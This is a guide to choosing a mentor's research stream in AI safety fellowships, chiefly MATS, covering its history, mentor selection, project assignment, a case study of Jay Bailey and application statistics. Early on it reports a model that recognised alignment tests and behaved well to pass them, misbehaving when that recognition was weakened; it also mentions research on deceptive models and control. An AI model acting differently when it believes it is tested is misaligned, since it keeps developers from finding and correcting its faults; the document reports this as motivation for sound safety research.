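# Choosing a first mentor's research stream in alignment fellowships

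## What it means to join a mentor's stream

AI alignment research is about getting very capable, general-purpose AI systems to act as their operators intend, according to a researcher's profile at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Some alignment researchers run experiments on current language models, while others work on mathematical theories of agents that nobody has built yet. People who study AI policy or the security of AI companies usually count as part of a wider field called AI safety. There is little agreement about which of this work matters most. After interviewing Ryan Kidd, who co-directs a large training program in the field, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Nathan Labenz thought that even the best-informed people disagree strongly. Newcomers therefore have no standard list of problems to start from, and many start from someone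 else's list.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes the common form of fellowship, in which several fellows work under a senior scientist, typically for about three months, and try to produce a research result. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish such programs in 2026, although many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

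The format exists partly because experienced researchers have little time to teach. In a survey for the winter 2023–24 cohort of Kidd's program, MATS, 95% of mentors said that one more fellow would slow progress on their own projects. The program reduces the burden on mentors by handling funding, housing, office space and much of the day-to-day support. MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. It has published more about itself than its peers have.

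### The terms, with one stream as the example

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical or Theory. Each track contains several streams. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, plus the fellows who join them. A mentor is the senior researcher who selects those fellows and supervises their project. A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that people pursue together, based on a view of what would make AI safe.

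Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs one of the best-known streams. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes the stream's agenda, which is to identify the obstacles to a good outcome by the time AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, then work on those that researchers can study in today's models. A fellow might look for signs of deception in a model or explain why it took a worrying action.

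The agenda comes with a framing of the problem, meaning the mentor's view of which risks matter, which assumptions hold and what counts as progress. The framing includes a threat model (an account of how AI could cause serious harm) and a theory of change (an account of how a piece of research would reduce that harm).

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team explains its approach with an example that shows both the threat model and the theory of change. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then weakened the internal signal for this recognition, and misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The threat model is that a system behaves well in tests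 and worse in use, so its developers release it without knowing its faults. In the general theory of change given by *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can quickly build tools for monitoring and controlling models.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that a person might be able to read. It scored the method by how accurately a limited number of parts could rebuild the original activity, but later concluded that nobody knew what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing the method on a task. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. This disappointment is why the team now wants every project to have a "proxy task",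 an objective test that stands in for the real goal.

One commenter on the post, a researcher working on a theory of agency, objected that reasoning from theories of change steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest, incremental approaches. A fellow in Nanda's stream spends three months working roughly according to the second view.

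The same mentor can also change how they frame their research. An older MATS page, *AI Interpretability*, describes Nanda's team as reverse-engineering the algorithms that language models learn. Nanda now says on the MATS site that he grew pessimistic about the ambitious version of that project from mid-2024, and he publicly explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Fellows who joined the stream a few years apart probably came away with different ideas of what research was worth doing.

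Deference means holding a view because someone trusted holds it, without having judged the reasons for it. A fellow who insists on proxy tasks because Nanda does is deferring, while one who knows the sparse autoencoder story and can say why it is or isn't convincing has their own view. Both may run the same experiments, so deference is hard to detect from a fellow's output. It isn't always a mistake, since nobody can re-examine a whole research agenda in the first week of a job.

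### From application to extension

Applicants to the winter 2027 round of MATS pick their streams about four months before they begin work, and mostly before they have spoken to the mentor. General applications closed on September 6, 2026. Applicants spent a few hours on written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and named two references. Those who advanced applied to individual streams in September. Empirical track applicants first completed one or two further assessments. Mentors review candidates in October and early November, often with interviews or work tests, and a matching process then uses both sides' rankings to determine offers. The program starts on January 19, 2027. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17.

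The main MATS program is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS, Winter 2027 fellows will receive $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows spend most of the first week or two choosing a project. MATS says that in the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at an opening session, fellows try some for about a week and then submit preferences, and whoever proposed the project becomes the main supervisor. Other mentors offer a short list of projects or assign a direction.

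Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a Research Plan. In winter 2023–24, MATS required the plan to include a threat model, a theory of change to address it, and a project to carry out that theory of change. Ten alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The assignment matters for fellows' independence because they have to explain the reasoning behind their project in their own words while they can still change course. A good plan could still be a faithful copy of the mentor's views, though. MATS said it wanted to train fellows in research strategy and give them material for grant applications, and many did reuse their plans in applications.

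The program ends with a symposium, where fellows present their results to each other and to outside researchers. In winter 2023–24, fellows gave ten-minute talks; for summer 2026, MATS announced posters.

After the main program, selected fellows continue their research in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, with more autonomy but usually the same mentor. The extension begins about two weeks after the main program ends. MATS decides whom to accept based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones. About 75% of all fellows continue, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. When MATS reported on its winter 2023–24 program, it had accepted 72% of 50 extension applicants, and its decisions still depended partly on outside funding.

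Because of the extension, the choice of stream matters more than it would if the program lasted only three months. Most fellows who join a stream end up working on or near one mentor's agenda for nine to fifteen months, and they need that mentor's support to continue.

### What the mentor, the research manager and the other fellows do

Mentors choose whom to admit, help to define the project and give feedback on it. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and an average of three, so a minority received far more than the rest. Mentors in that cohort would most often "shape" the fellow's choice of project, though some assigned topics outright.

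The research manager is a MATS employee who follows the projects of a whole stream. The job began as a trial with the mentor Ethan Perez in autumn 2023. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then summarized the answers in a weekly report for Perez, who said the notes provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. MATS extended the system to most streams in the following cohort. The median fellow in that cohort estimated that it had helped them accomplish 10% more, but there was no comparison group to test this.

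Research managers can also question a project's direction. One fellow in that cohort said their research manager had encouraged them to think about theory of change and the higher-level motivation for the work. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) invites candidates with a background in theory to give fellows feedback on these matters. This gives fellows someone to talk to who knows the project and did not write the agenda. But a research manager also works for the mentor's benefit, and a fellow in conflict with a mentor would do better to see the community manager, whose job in the winter 2023–24 program included handling such disputes.

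A fellow may share a project with others in the same stream, and also shares an office, meals and often housing with fellows from other streams, who are the people most likely to start from a different threat model. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The gap is modest and the ratings are retrospective, so the survey is weak evidence that peers matter more than mentors, but better evidence that fellows learn from more than their own stream.

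### From one mentor to a hundred

The first MATS participants had no choice of stream because the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. The program began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. According to SERI's description at the time, participants started with a paid six-week trial of ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and expanded an earlier piece of research from a selection Hubinger had made. Based on the results, Hubinger decided who could go on to two months of research on a problem from Hubinger's list.

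The next cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page. Before the main program, fellows did a two-week research sprint to test their fit with a mentor. A commenter on SERI's announcement compared this to a PhD program that admits students straight into one laboratory, and suggested two or three shorter sprints with different mentors instead. MATS's current published calendar has no such rotation between streams.

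MATS then grew quickly. Its *Winter 2023* page lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors for the winter of 2022–23, and by summer 2026 there were about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor fell from about 3.4 to about 1.2, though mentors often share a stream. MATS added a third annual cohort in autumn 2026.

MATS now offers seven tracks. Theory, Empirical, Systems Security, Policy & Governance, and Strategy & Forecasting are the older ones. Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building first ran in autumn 2026, and Founding & Field-Building is for people who want to start organizations rather than write papers. Kidd likens MATS to an index fund that treats many theories of change as valid. That may be sensible for an institution with a hundred mentors, but a fellow joins only one stream and doesn't get the same diversification.

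### Other mentored programs

MATS has several neighbors, which differ in length, place and how they assign mentors:

- Anthropic runs its own fellowship, with cohorts that began in May and July 2026, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.
- OpenAI has a Safety Fellowship, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* groups with MATS among the most competitive technical programs.
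- Astra, a program of the Berkeley research center Constellation, lasts about six months in the listing of *Programs Directory*.
- LASR Labs takes fellows for 13 weeks in London, according to the same directory.
- SPAR is part-time and remote, and easier to enter: about 20% of applicants who tried for three to five projects got a place in fall 2025, by the estimate in *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.
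- Pivotal scheduled a nine-week cohort in London for summer 2026, with an outside mentor and a research manager for each fellow and about 25 peers.
- ERA, in Cambridge, covers both technical and governance research and lists its latest cohort in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.
- GovAI concentrates on policy and governance, and receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

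The first question for an applicant is what they can learn about a mentor in advance and how much of the choice of stream is theirs. The second is whether fellows take on a mentor's framing within weeks or more slowly, and whether they can learn it without merely deferring to it. The third is whether people stay in the line of work where they started, or whether a first stream is easier to leave than it looks.

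## Which streams are on offer and how to judge one

Applicants to MATS choose from a list of streams that MATS has already narrowed. In summer 2022 the program accepted every researcher who applied to mentor, but for winter 2026 it accepted 27%. MATS makes these choices to put together a whole program, which is a different task from finding the best stream for one newcomer.

### How MATS picks its mentors

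Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write in their review of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort that the goal is a "diverse portfolio of research bets". A mentor's value depends on who else is in the program, so a fifth mentor on a popular agenda may add less than the first on an obscure one. At that time, MATS's executives judged prospective mentors themselves, asking how far the agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and how much research and mentoring the candidate had done. They could also choose an agenda for its "exploration value", for example if it might lead to a new paradigm. They worried that, with about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, favoring one style of research could push the whole field toward it.

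Funders also influence which streams are offered. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of fellows depends on how much money MATS receives, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the cohort's mentors. MATS therefore has a reason to prefer agendas that funders already like, although outsiders can't easily tell how often this has decided whether a stream was offered.

For winter 2024–25, MATS brought in outside advisors to help choose mentors. It had applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, and it expected to admit 80 fellows. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and recruited 12, who came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Four advisors rated the median application. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It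 also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset the advisors' biases. MATS calls this system a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors and mentors choose fellows.

A place on the list therefore means that a few people who know the area thought well of the mentor. It is much weaker evidence that the agenda is better than one in another track, because most advisors concentrated on candidates in their own field. An 8 for an interpretability researcher probably came from people who already thought interpretability was worth doing. A commenter on MATS's description also objected that its summary statistics gave outsiders little information, and wanted names.

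An agenda's absence from the list doesn't mean much. In summer 2023, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. A researcher who isn't listed may have been too busy or may mentor elsewhere.

### How the agendas changed between 2022 and 2026

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, MATS's announcement for that summer's cohort, named six mentors and explained why the organizers wanted a mix of agendas. Nobody knew which approach would work, so they hoped to "decorrelate failure", meaning that one mistaken assumption shouldn't make every agenda fail.

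By the following winter, MATS listed 17 mentors. Several, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares, were known for mathematical or conceptual work on agents in general. Others studied existing systems. Owain Evans worked on aligning language models and Beth Barnes on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Applicants could also propose research independent of any mentor's agenda, though MATS expected to be more selective with those who did.

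Interpretability then grew quickly. It made up about a fifth of the projects in MATS's *Summer 2023*, while evaluations and demonstrations of model capabilities made up about a third. A cohort later, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, and Rocket and colleagues reported that MATS planned to reduce its dominance. By summer 2026 other topics had overtaken it. For *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of that round's applications, MATS staff sorted 34 streams open to Empirical applicants and counted 13 in AI control and oversight, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 8 in interpretability, with one stream in two groups. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. The count leaves out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process. Because these figures variously count projects,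 presentations and streams, they show little more than the direction of change.

The list also extends well beyond alignment. For autumn 2026, MATS offered streams on protective equipment against engineered pathogens, benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, and scenario forecasting that builds on the report *AI 2027*. Its *Strategy and Forecasting* track has streams on how Congress can oversee an executive branch accelerated by AI, and on "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will lose economic power bit by bit. Theory, which gave the program its original name, is now one of seven tracks. MATS describes that track's subjects as agent foundations, formal models of trust and agency, the theory of interpretability, and AI welfare.

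A stream's current project descriptions are a better guide than its name, because the work can change while the name stays the same. In 2024, MATS listed shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values, under agency research along with other theoretical work. The 2026 shard theory stream advertises practical methods, such as steering a model by altering its internal activity and making it unlearn things. Applicants who are "theory-minded" may still help to formalize shard theory, but someone who applied because of a five-year-old blog post would be surprised by the practical focus.

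### What an applicant can find out

An applicant can examine a stream's theory of change before contacting anyone, for example by writing down each step between a finished project and a lower risk, then marking the steps that depend on other people. A mentor on the 2026 Empirical track wants fellows to demonstrate attacks on real AI products. According to MATS, the aim is to force companies to invest in alignment techniques that would fix the underlying weaknesses. The project could succeed and still change nothing if companies patch only the particular hole. *Mauricio Baker*, MATS's page for an AI policy stream, lists work on verifying AI treaties as one option, which would help mainly if governments want to sign one.

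Every agenda depends on a claim like this, so finding one is no reason to reject the stream. Identifying the claim gives the applicant something specific to believe or doubt, and an idea of what new evidence should change their mind. It also helps with the application, since MATS wants Empirical fellows to be able to explain why their work reduces risk from frontier models. There is no good evidence that this exercise leads to better research. Experts disagree about these agendas, and an applicant with a few months of reading is unlikely to settle the matter, but they can at least avoid spending a winter on an argument they find unconvincing.

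The mentor's time is easier to check, because most stream pages give the length and frequency of meetings. Mentors usually offer 30 to 60 minutes a week plus messages. This matters because MATS found in its alumni survey that mentors who helped less tended to have very little time. But streams with similar meeting time can offer different support. A biosecurity mentor on the autumn 2026 list meets fellows twice a week for half an hour and warns that they will get no help with debugging code. Another offers one weekly meeting but expects the fellow to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student in the same lab. Applicants should also ask how many fellows share the mentor. In winter 2024–25, the median fellow was due to work with a mentor who had three fellows.

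A mentor's experience is harder to judge from a web page. Of the 23 mentors whom Rocket and colleagues list for winter 2023–24, 16 were new to the program, and mentors in that cohort thought their mentoring had improved by 18% on average. The figure is a self-estimate, but it suggests that new mentors partly learn how to mentor from their fellows. Returning mentors have at least done it before. MATS uses ratings from fellows and research managers to help decide how many fellows a returning mentor gets, but it keeps the details of selection confidential. The best substitute is to write to two or three former fellows, including one who didn't publish with the mentor, because a successful co-author will naturally remember the stream kindly.

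Streams also differ in who chooses the project. These examples come from the program's 2026 pages and from Baker's:

| Stream | Scheduled contact | Choice of project | Way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weekly project meeting | Mentors pitch projects, and fellows can pitch too | Often with several mentors; some teams also meet daily |
| Alignment Research Center | At least one hour a week, often two or three | Mentor and fellow decide together, within the center's research goals | In the center's office, with about a quarter of the time spent collaborating or learning about others' research |
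| Google DeepMind, monitoring and stress-testing | Weekly project meeting | Fellows pick from a list and shouldn't expect to pursue their own idea | Teams of two or three, in short sprints with deadlines |
| Google DeepMind, scheming and control | 30 to 60 minutes a week, plus an optional monthly career talk | Fellows pick from about five projects or make a strong case for their own | The fellow runs the project and treats the mentor's suggestions as advice |
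| Shard theory | Weekly one-to-one and team lunch | Mentor and fellow talk through ideas | Fellows mostly work things out on their own between meetings |
| Mauricio Baker, AI policy | About an hour a week, remotely | Several suggested projects, or the fellow's own | Small teams where possible |

A ready-made project saves time in a short program. In MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*, one mentor asks most fellows to choose from a list of the mentor's projects because fellows who do so can start technical work sooner and usually get better results. Most of these projects take longer than the main program, so the mentor strongly prefers fellows who want to stay for the extension. This matters for applicants who have to be back at university in April.

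The drawback of an assigned project is less practice at choosing what to work on. Rocket and colleagues count this skill, which they call "taste", among the three things MATS tries to teach. It includes judging which questions to pursue and when to abandon one. Fellows in winter 2023–24 thought their taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, less than their technical depth (1.53) or breadth of knowledge (1.93). Those figures aren't broken down by how the project came about, so they can't show whether assigned projects limit improvement in taste. A sensible compromise for a first stream is a list of several projects and a mentor who will explain why those were chosen over others. Applicants should also ask whether the project will be ready on the first day.

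Fit with one's skills seems the simplest criterion to check, since mentors publish their requirements. The Alignment Research Center wants mathematical maturity, while the Empirical track calls for strong Python and the ability to run experiments quickly, and degrees count for little. In summer 2026, mentors in the interpretability streams favored applicants with high mathematics scores, while those in capability evaluations did not. Requirements help applicants judge whether a mentor might want them, but not whether they will want to do the work day after day. The easiest way to find that out is to try a small version of the work, for example by reproducing a result from one of the mentor's papers and then attempting something the paper doesn't cover.

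Alumni rate their peers at least as highly as their mentors, but applicants can't easily judge the other fellows in advance because the mentor hasn't chosen them yet. Applicants can ask whether fellows in the stream share projects, whether they sit in the same office, and whether the mentor is there too. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported finding five potential collaborators during the program. Many of these presumably came from other streams, so a fellow with a solitary project in Berkeley or London still has company, and much more of it than a remote fellow with a solitary project.

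Last, an applicant can look at where earlier fellows went. The Anthropic stream advertises that its fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, but gives no numbers. MATS has analyzed where its alumni went by cohort rather than by stream, using a voluntary survey that the more successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. To get figures for a single stream, applicants have to count the fellows themselves. MATS's page for each past cohort lists papers and the fellows who worked on them, and an hour of searching will show what most of those fellows do now. For example, the summer 2023 page credits Asa Cooper Stickland as a fellow on a paper with Evans, and by the next winter Stickland was a MATS mentor.

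Such a list leaves out fellows without a paper. A strong record may also reflect whom the mentor admitted more than what the mentor taught. The list is still useful for seeing which mentors help their fellows get opportunities. In the alumni survey, 21 respondents said a reference from their mentor had helped them, and a reference counts most with people who know the mentor.

### One mentor or a shared stream

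Most streams commit a fellow to one or two named people, but one application to the Anthropic stream covers all of its mentors, who share infrastructure and often supervise projects together. Fellows in that stream get a project and a primary mentor only after the opening pitches and trial week. Some projects also have co-mentors who are just as involved.

A shared stream lets fellows choose a supervisor after meeting the candidates and trying some of the work. An applicant to a single-mentor stream has to choose from a web page and perhaps an interview. In a shared stream, a co-mentor can also step in if the primary mentor becomes too busy with a product launch. But someone who applies to work with one particular Anthropic researcher may not get a project with that person, and will not know in September what they will be working on in February.

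A shared stream may offer less variety than its size suggests. The Anthropic projects range from control to model welfare, but the mentors share an employer, access to the same models, and probably many assumptions about how AI will develop. A fellow who wants those assumptions challenged might do better with a single mentor at a small nonprofit and a desk near people from other streams. Google DeepMind's mentors fall somewhere in between. In one of their streams, the mentor expects to run project selection jointly with colleagues but describes a separate style of supervision.

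The shared stream is usually the better choice for an applicant who is sure of the kind of work but doesn't know the people. An applicant who has read one researcher's papers closely, and has questions about them, gains more from a stream where that researcher will certainly be the mentor.

### Choosing by mentor or by topic

An applicant may have to choose between an excellent mentor on a topic they find dull and an unknown mentor on a topic they love. The case for the excellent mentor is that research skill carries over to other topics. In 2022 MATS explained that it was designed around one-to-one work with a mentor because it believed this was the best and quickest way to learn alignment research. It wanted fellows to start on the mentor's agenda and eventually become able to pursue original ones. If that is right, the first topic is mostly practice. Topics also go out of date. Nanda's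 stream changed its approach within a few years, and a fellow who had learned how to design a convincing experiment lost less than one who had mainly learned about sparse autoencoders.

Jesse Hoogland's career fits this view. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Hoogland was a fellow in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and now runs Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside networks during training. This is only one career, and MATS chose to feature it, so it is weak evidence.

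The case for choosing by topic starts with motivation, because a fellow spends far more of the week on the work than with the mentor. Daily work in interpretability and policy research is so different that even a superb mentor can't make one feel like the other. The topic also affects what fellows do afterward, because most continue the same project in the extension and use the results to apply for jobs. Jay Bailey, a software engineer who went through MATS, takes this side in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He advises people to aim for good research in a particular subfield and to treat the program as a step toward it.

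Neither side can cite a comparison of fellows who chose one way with those who chose the other. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, but they had all chosen a mentor and a topic together.

Applicants can find out more about a topic than about a mentor before the program begins. Anyone can try a topic at home for a few weeks, but a mentor's quality remains mostly hidden until the program starts, and applicants who choose purely by mentor often end up choosing by fame. It makes sense to use the topic to narrow the list to the kinds of work one can do and would like to do, then choose among the remaining streams by mentor. The exception is an applicant who already knows a mentor well, say from a shorter project together, and should use that knowledge.

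### The case of Jay Bailey

Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three or four years, with little or no machine learning experience, before a grant paid for him to retrain. He later said his aim was to get into MATS. He applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him and whose work seemed at least somewhat relevant, and both Evans and Barnes accepted him for the winter of 2022–23.

Bailey chose by theory of change. Barnes was working on evaluations, and Bailey imagined a researcher building a frightening demonstration of an AI system doing something bad, and nobody with power paying attention. Governments didn't seem to care, and he doubted that AI companies would care enough to act. Evans's work on language models didn't seem to address the hardest parts of alignment either, but Bailey chose him because the work could help if such models grew into general intelligence.

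The two months went poorly. The series of projects Evans had in mind wasn't quite ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared it would help make models more capable. Bailey disagreed but complied, and afterward found it harder to start things on his own. He also spent much of his time studying mathematics, because the ambitious people around him talked about solving the entire alignment problem and he thought that would require it. Other fellows did well under Evans. MATS's summer 2023 page credits five of them with two papers they wrote with him.

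By the end Bailey had become interested in interpretability, the only agenda that seemed both open to him and useful even if alignment was fairly hard. He worked through Nanda's teaching materials at home and applied to MATS again, this time only to Nanda. The selection included a two-week research sprint with a partner. Bailey's partner was quick, had arrived with an idea and lived in a different time zone, so Bailey was always a day behind. After a week the partner suggested finishing separately. Bailey had no idea what to do next on his own, and he gave up a few days later.

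By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, whom he had met through MATS. They were studying a network trained to imitate a game-playing agent, hoping to find something like goals inside it. Bailey struggled until they divided the work so that he did the engineering tasks Bloom kept postponing and Bloom did nearly all the analysis. Bailey explains this with comparative advantage. If Bloom is five times as productive at research but only twice as productive at engineering, the project gains when Bailey does the engineering, even though Bloom is better at both.

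Meanwhile, the assumption behind his first choice no longer held. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks after he turned to interpretability. Over the following months, AI companies committed to having their models tested for dangerous behavior, and the UK government organized an international summit and promised £100 million for an AI safety task force. A frightening demonstration could now get people's attention. Bailey applied for jobs in evaluations, got far in the hiring process at Apollo Research, and took a position at the UK task force.

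Bailey's clearest avoidable error was not talking to Barnes or Evans before choosing between them. Barnes's group, now called METR, was already working on evaluations of GPT-4. Bailey thinks a conversation might have shown him that at least one leading company took such tests seriously, which he doubted. Barnes may not have been free to discuss an unreleased model. Still, an hour's call was short compared with a two-month commitment, and he might also have learned that Evans's projects weren't ready.

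Bailey could also have avoided the mathematics. He says he partly knew at the time that he would never catch up with people who had competed in mathematical olympiads, and that he avoided thinking about what that implied. He could have avoided the six months of interpretability funding too, since he accepted the money before the sprint had tested whether the work suited him.

It is less clear that he was wrong to apply widely, which he regrets because it left him with work that didn't excite him. Under current rules, applicants may apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks where they advance, and so many are rejected that applying to only one would be rash. His trouble began earlier, when he didn't know which subfield he wanted. Someone who does know can apply to ten streams and still know which offer to hope for.

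Bailey couldn't have foreseen how strongly governments and the public would respond to GPT-4, and he forgives himself for that. He also couldn't have predicted Evans's decision about the deception result, or that his sprint partner would always be a day ahead. He still endorses his reasons for moving to interpretability, given what he knew then, and that seems right. His doubt about evaluations was reasonable in late 2022, and because he had spelled out the assumption behind it, he could tell when it no longer held and go back to evaluations.

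His story ended well, and people whose attempts ended badly are less likely to write them up. It is also unclear whether he would have thrived with Barnes in 2023, when he had less experience with language models. Other applicants can still use the signs that led him to decide interpretability wasn't for him, which he listed in reply to a reader. No interpretability problem had ever gripped him, and the daily work felt like drudgery. Once he had tried the one or two techniques from Nanda's demonstrations, he didn't know what to try next, and he had trouble reasoning from the field's larger goal to a concrete task. He had none of these problems with evaluations. Applicants could look for the same signs during a few weekends of trial work, well before a mentor or funder is counting on them.

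## How applicants and mentors are matched

Applicants who have chosen a few streams still need a mentor to choose them, and most applicants drop out of the process before any mentor ranks them. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

### The round for January 2027

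After the general application for the January 2027 cohort, MATS ran what it calls central evaluations. Empirical applicants took extra tests of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding test that could take three to five hours. On the other six tracks, everyone who passed the general application went straight to choosing streams. During this stage, MATS contacted references only for selected candidates.

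Applicants to a stream answered questions set by its mentor. Most answers were short, but some mentors wanted a research proposal. Applicants also ranked the streams. After the interviews and work tests, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS planned to send offers by mid-November.

Applicants submitted their rankings before interviews, so anyone who learned in an interview that a mentor would be away for half the program had already ranked their choices. MATS doesn't say whether applicants could revise their rankings, so it's worth asking before the summer 2027 round.

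*My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-hand account of the autumn 2026 round, which had much the same stages. The applicant had studied mathematics and computer science and published research in mathematics, but had no machine learning experience to put on a résumé. After the general application, the applicant had about a week to take two 90-minute tests and write to the streams. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed near the bottom of the scores people reported online, and assumed their chances were poor. Several weeks later, the OpenAI safety team offered a 25-minute interview, in which the applicant presented a paper they had received the day before and discussed the ideas in their written application. An offer came within days.

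One successful applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole process, including 20 to 25 on written answers for nine streams. Eight of the nine rejected the applicant. Much of the interview preparation was spent reading the interviewer's past papers, which never came up. The applicant thought the essay had earned the interview, and thinks it helped to propose something other than the obvious follow-up to a well-known paper. This is one person's guess, but it fits a process in which mentors read applicants' ideas before meeting them.

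### From separate applications to central review

Until recently, each mentor ran something close to a separate competition. For the winter 2026 cohort, applicants completed a common form and a separate application for each stream, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. Mentors judged applicants mainly on their answers to the stream's own application, and could add interviews or coding tests. MATS told applicants to apply to every stream that interested them. A strong applicant could receive several offers and choose among mentors they had already met. In summer 2024, one person interviewed with twelve mentors and received five offers.

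MATS moved to central review in steps. In the winter 2026 round, it added central scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation, but streams still reviewed their own applicants. In summer 2026, a central review decided for the first time who could apply to streams. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest against a rubric. As part of the grading, it used each résumé to label the applicant's skills as familiar, applied or expert, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*.

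The change saved mentors a lot of reading, but a mentor with unusual tastes might never see the applicant who would have suited them. It is unclear whether automated review is better or worse than human review at judging applicants. When MATS applied the résumé labels to two earlier cohorts, simple counts of those labels explained 5% and 6% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, while the human scores explained 16% and 18%. This is weak evidence against the full system because the comparison used only a crude part of it.

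MATS mentions central evaluations in its description of the January 2027 round but doesn't explain how it grades them. In the autumn 2026 round, it barred applicants from using language models for any part of their application unless a particular test allowed it.

### The analysis of the summer 2026 round

Most of the public data on this change come from 31 short, unsigned analyses that MATS (2026) generated on May 10 to help plan its autumn round. Whoever wrote them had access to applicants' records and mentors' confidential evaluations, and made recommendations to colleagues. The text refers in the third person to "Sanyu", who re-ran some of the data and is presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, the manager of the MATS application process. The notes on method list errors encountered during the run and cite a file called CLAUDE.md, the standard name for instructions to Anthropic's coding agent. The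 analyses therefore appear to be internal MATS work that an AI agent probably carried out and drafted under staff direction.

The authorship matters because the text and the tables sometimes disagree. Where they do, the tables are the safer guide.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the overall picture:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
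| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Advanced to stream applications | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, work test or other further consideration from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. An applicant ranked by any stream had about a two-in-three chance of an offer. After the first screen, central review removed 1,187 people, and mentors later passed over 615. No mentor had assessed most of the rejected applicants, so they learned nothing about what mentors thought of them.

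Offer rates also varied by track. About 6.4% of applicants who chose the Empirical track received offers, compared with 3.8% for Policy & Strategy and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure (the track names MATS used at the time). These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks.

### How the composite score worked

For Empirical applicants, MATS combined the grades into a composite score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Technical execution was weighted 50% for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. Before adding the parts, MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's past work was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

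Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research skills, 6 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. These are illustrative scores out of ten; the real composite ran from 0 to 4. If the applicant's past work is directly relevant, the composite is

0.50 × 8 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 = 4.00 + 2.10 + 1.05 = 7.15.

If it is distant, the research score shrinks from 8 to 4.8, and the composite is

0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 = 2.40 + 2.10 + 1.05 = 5.55.

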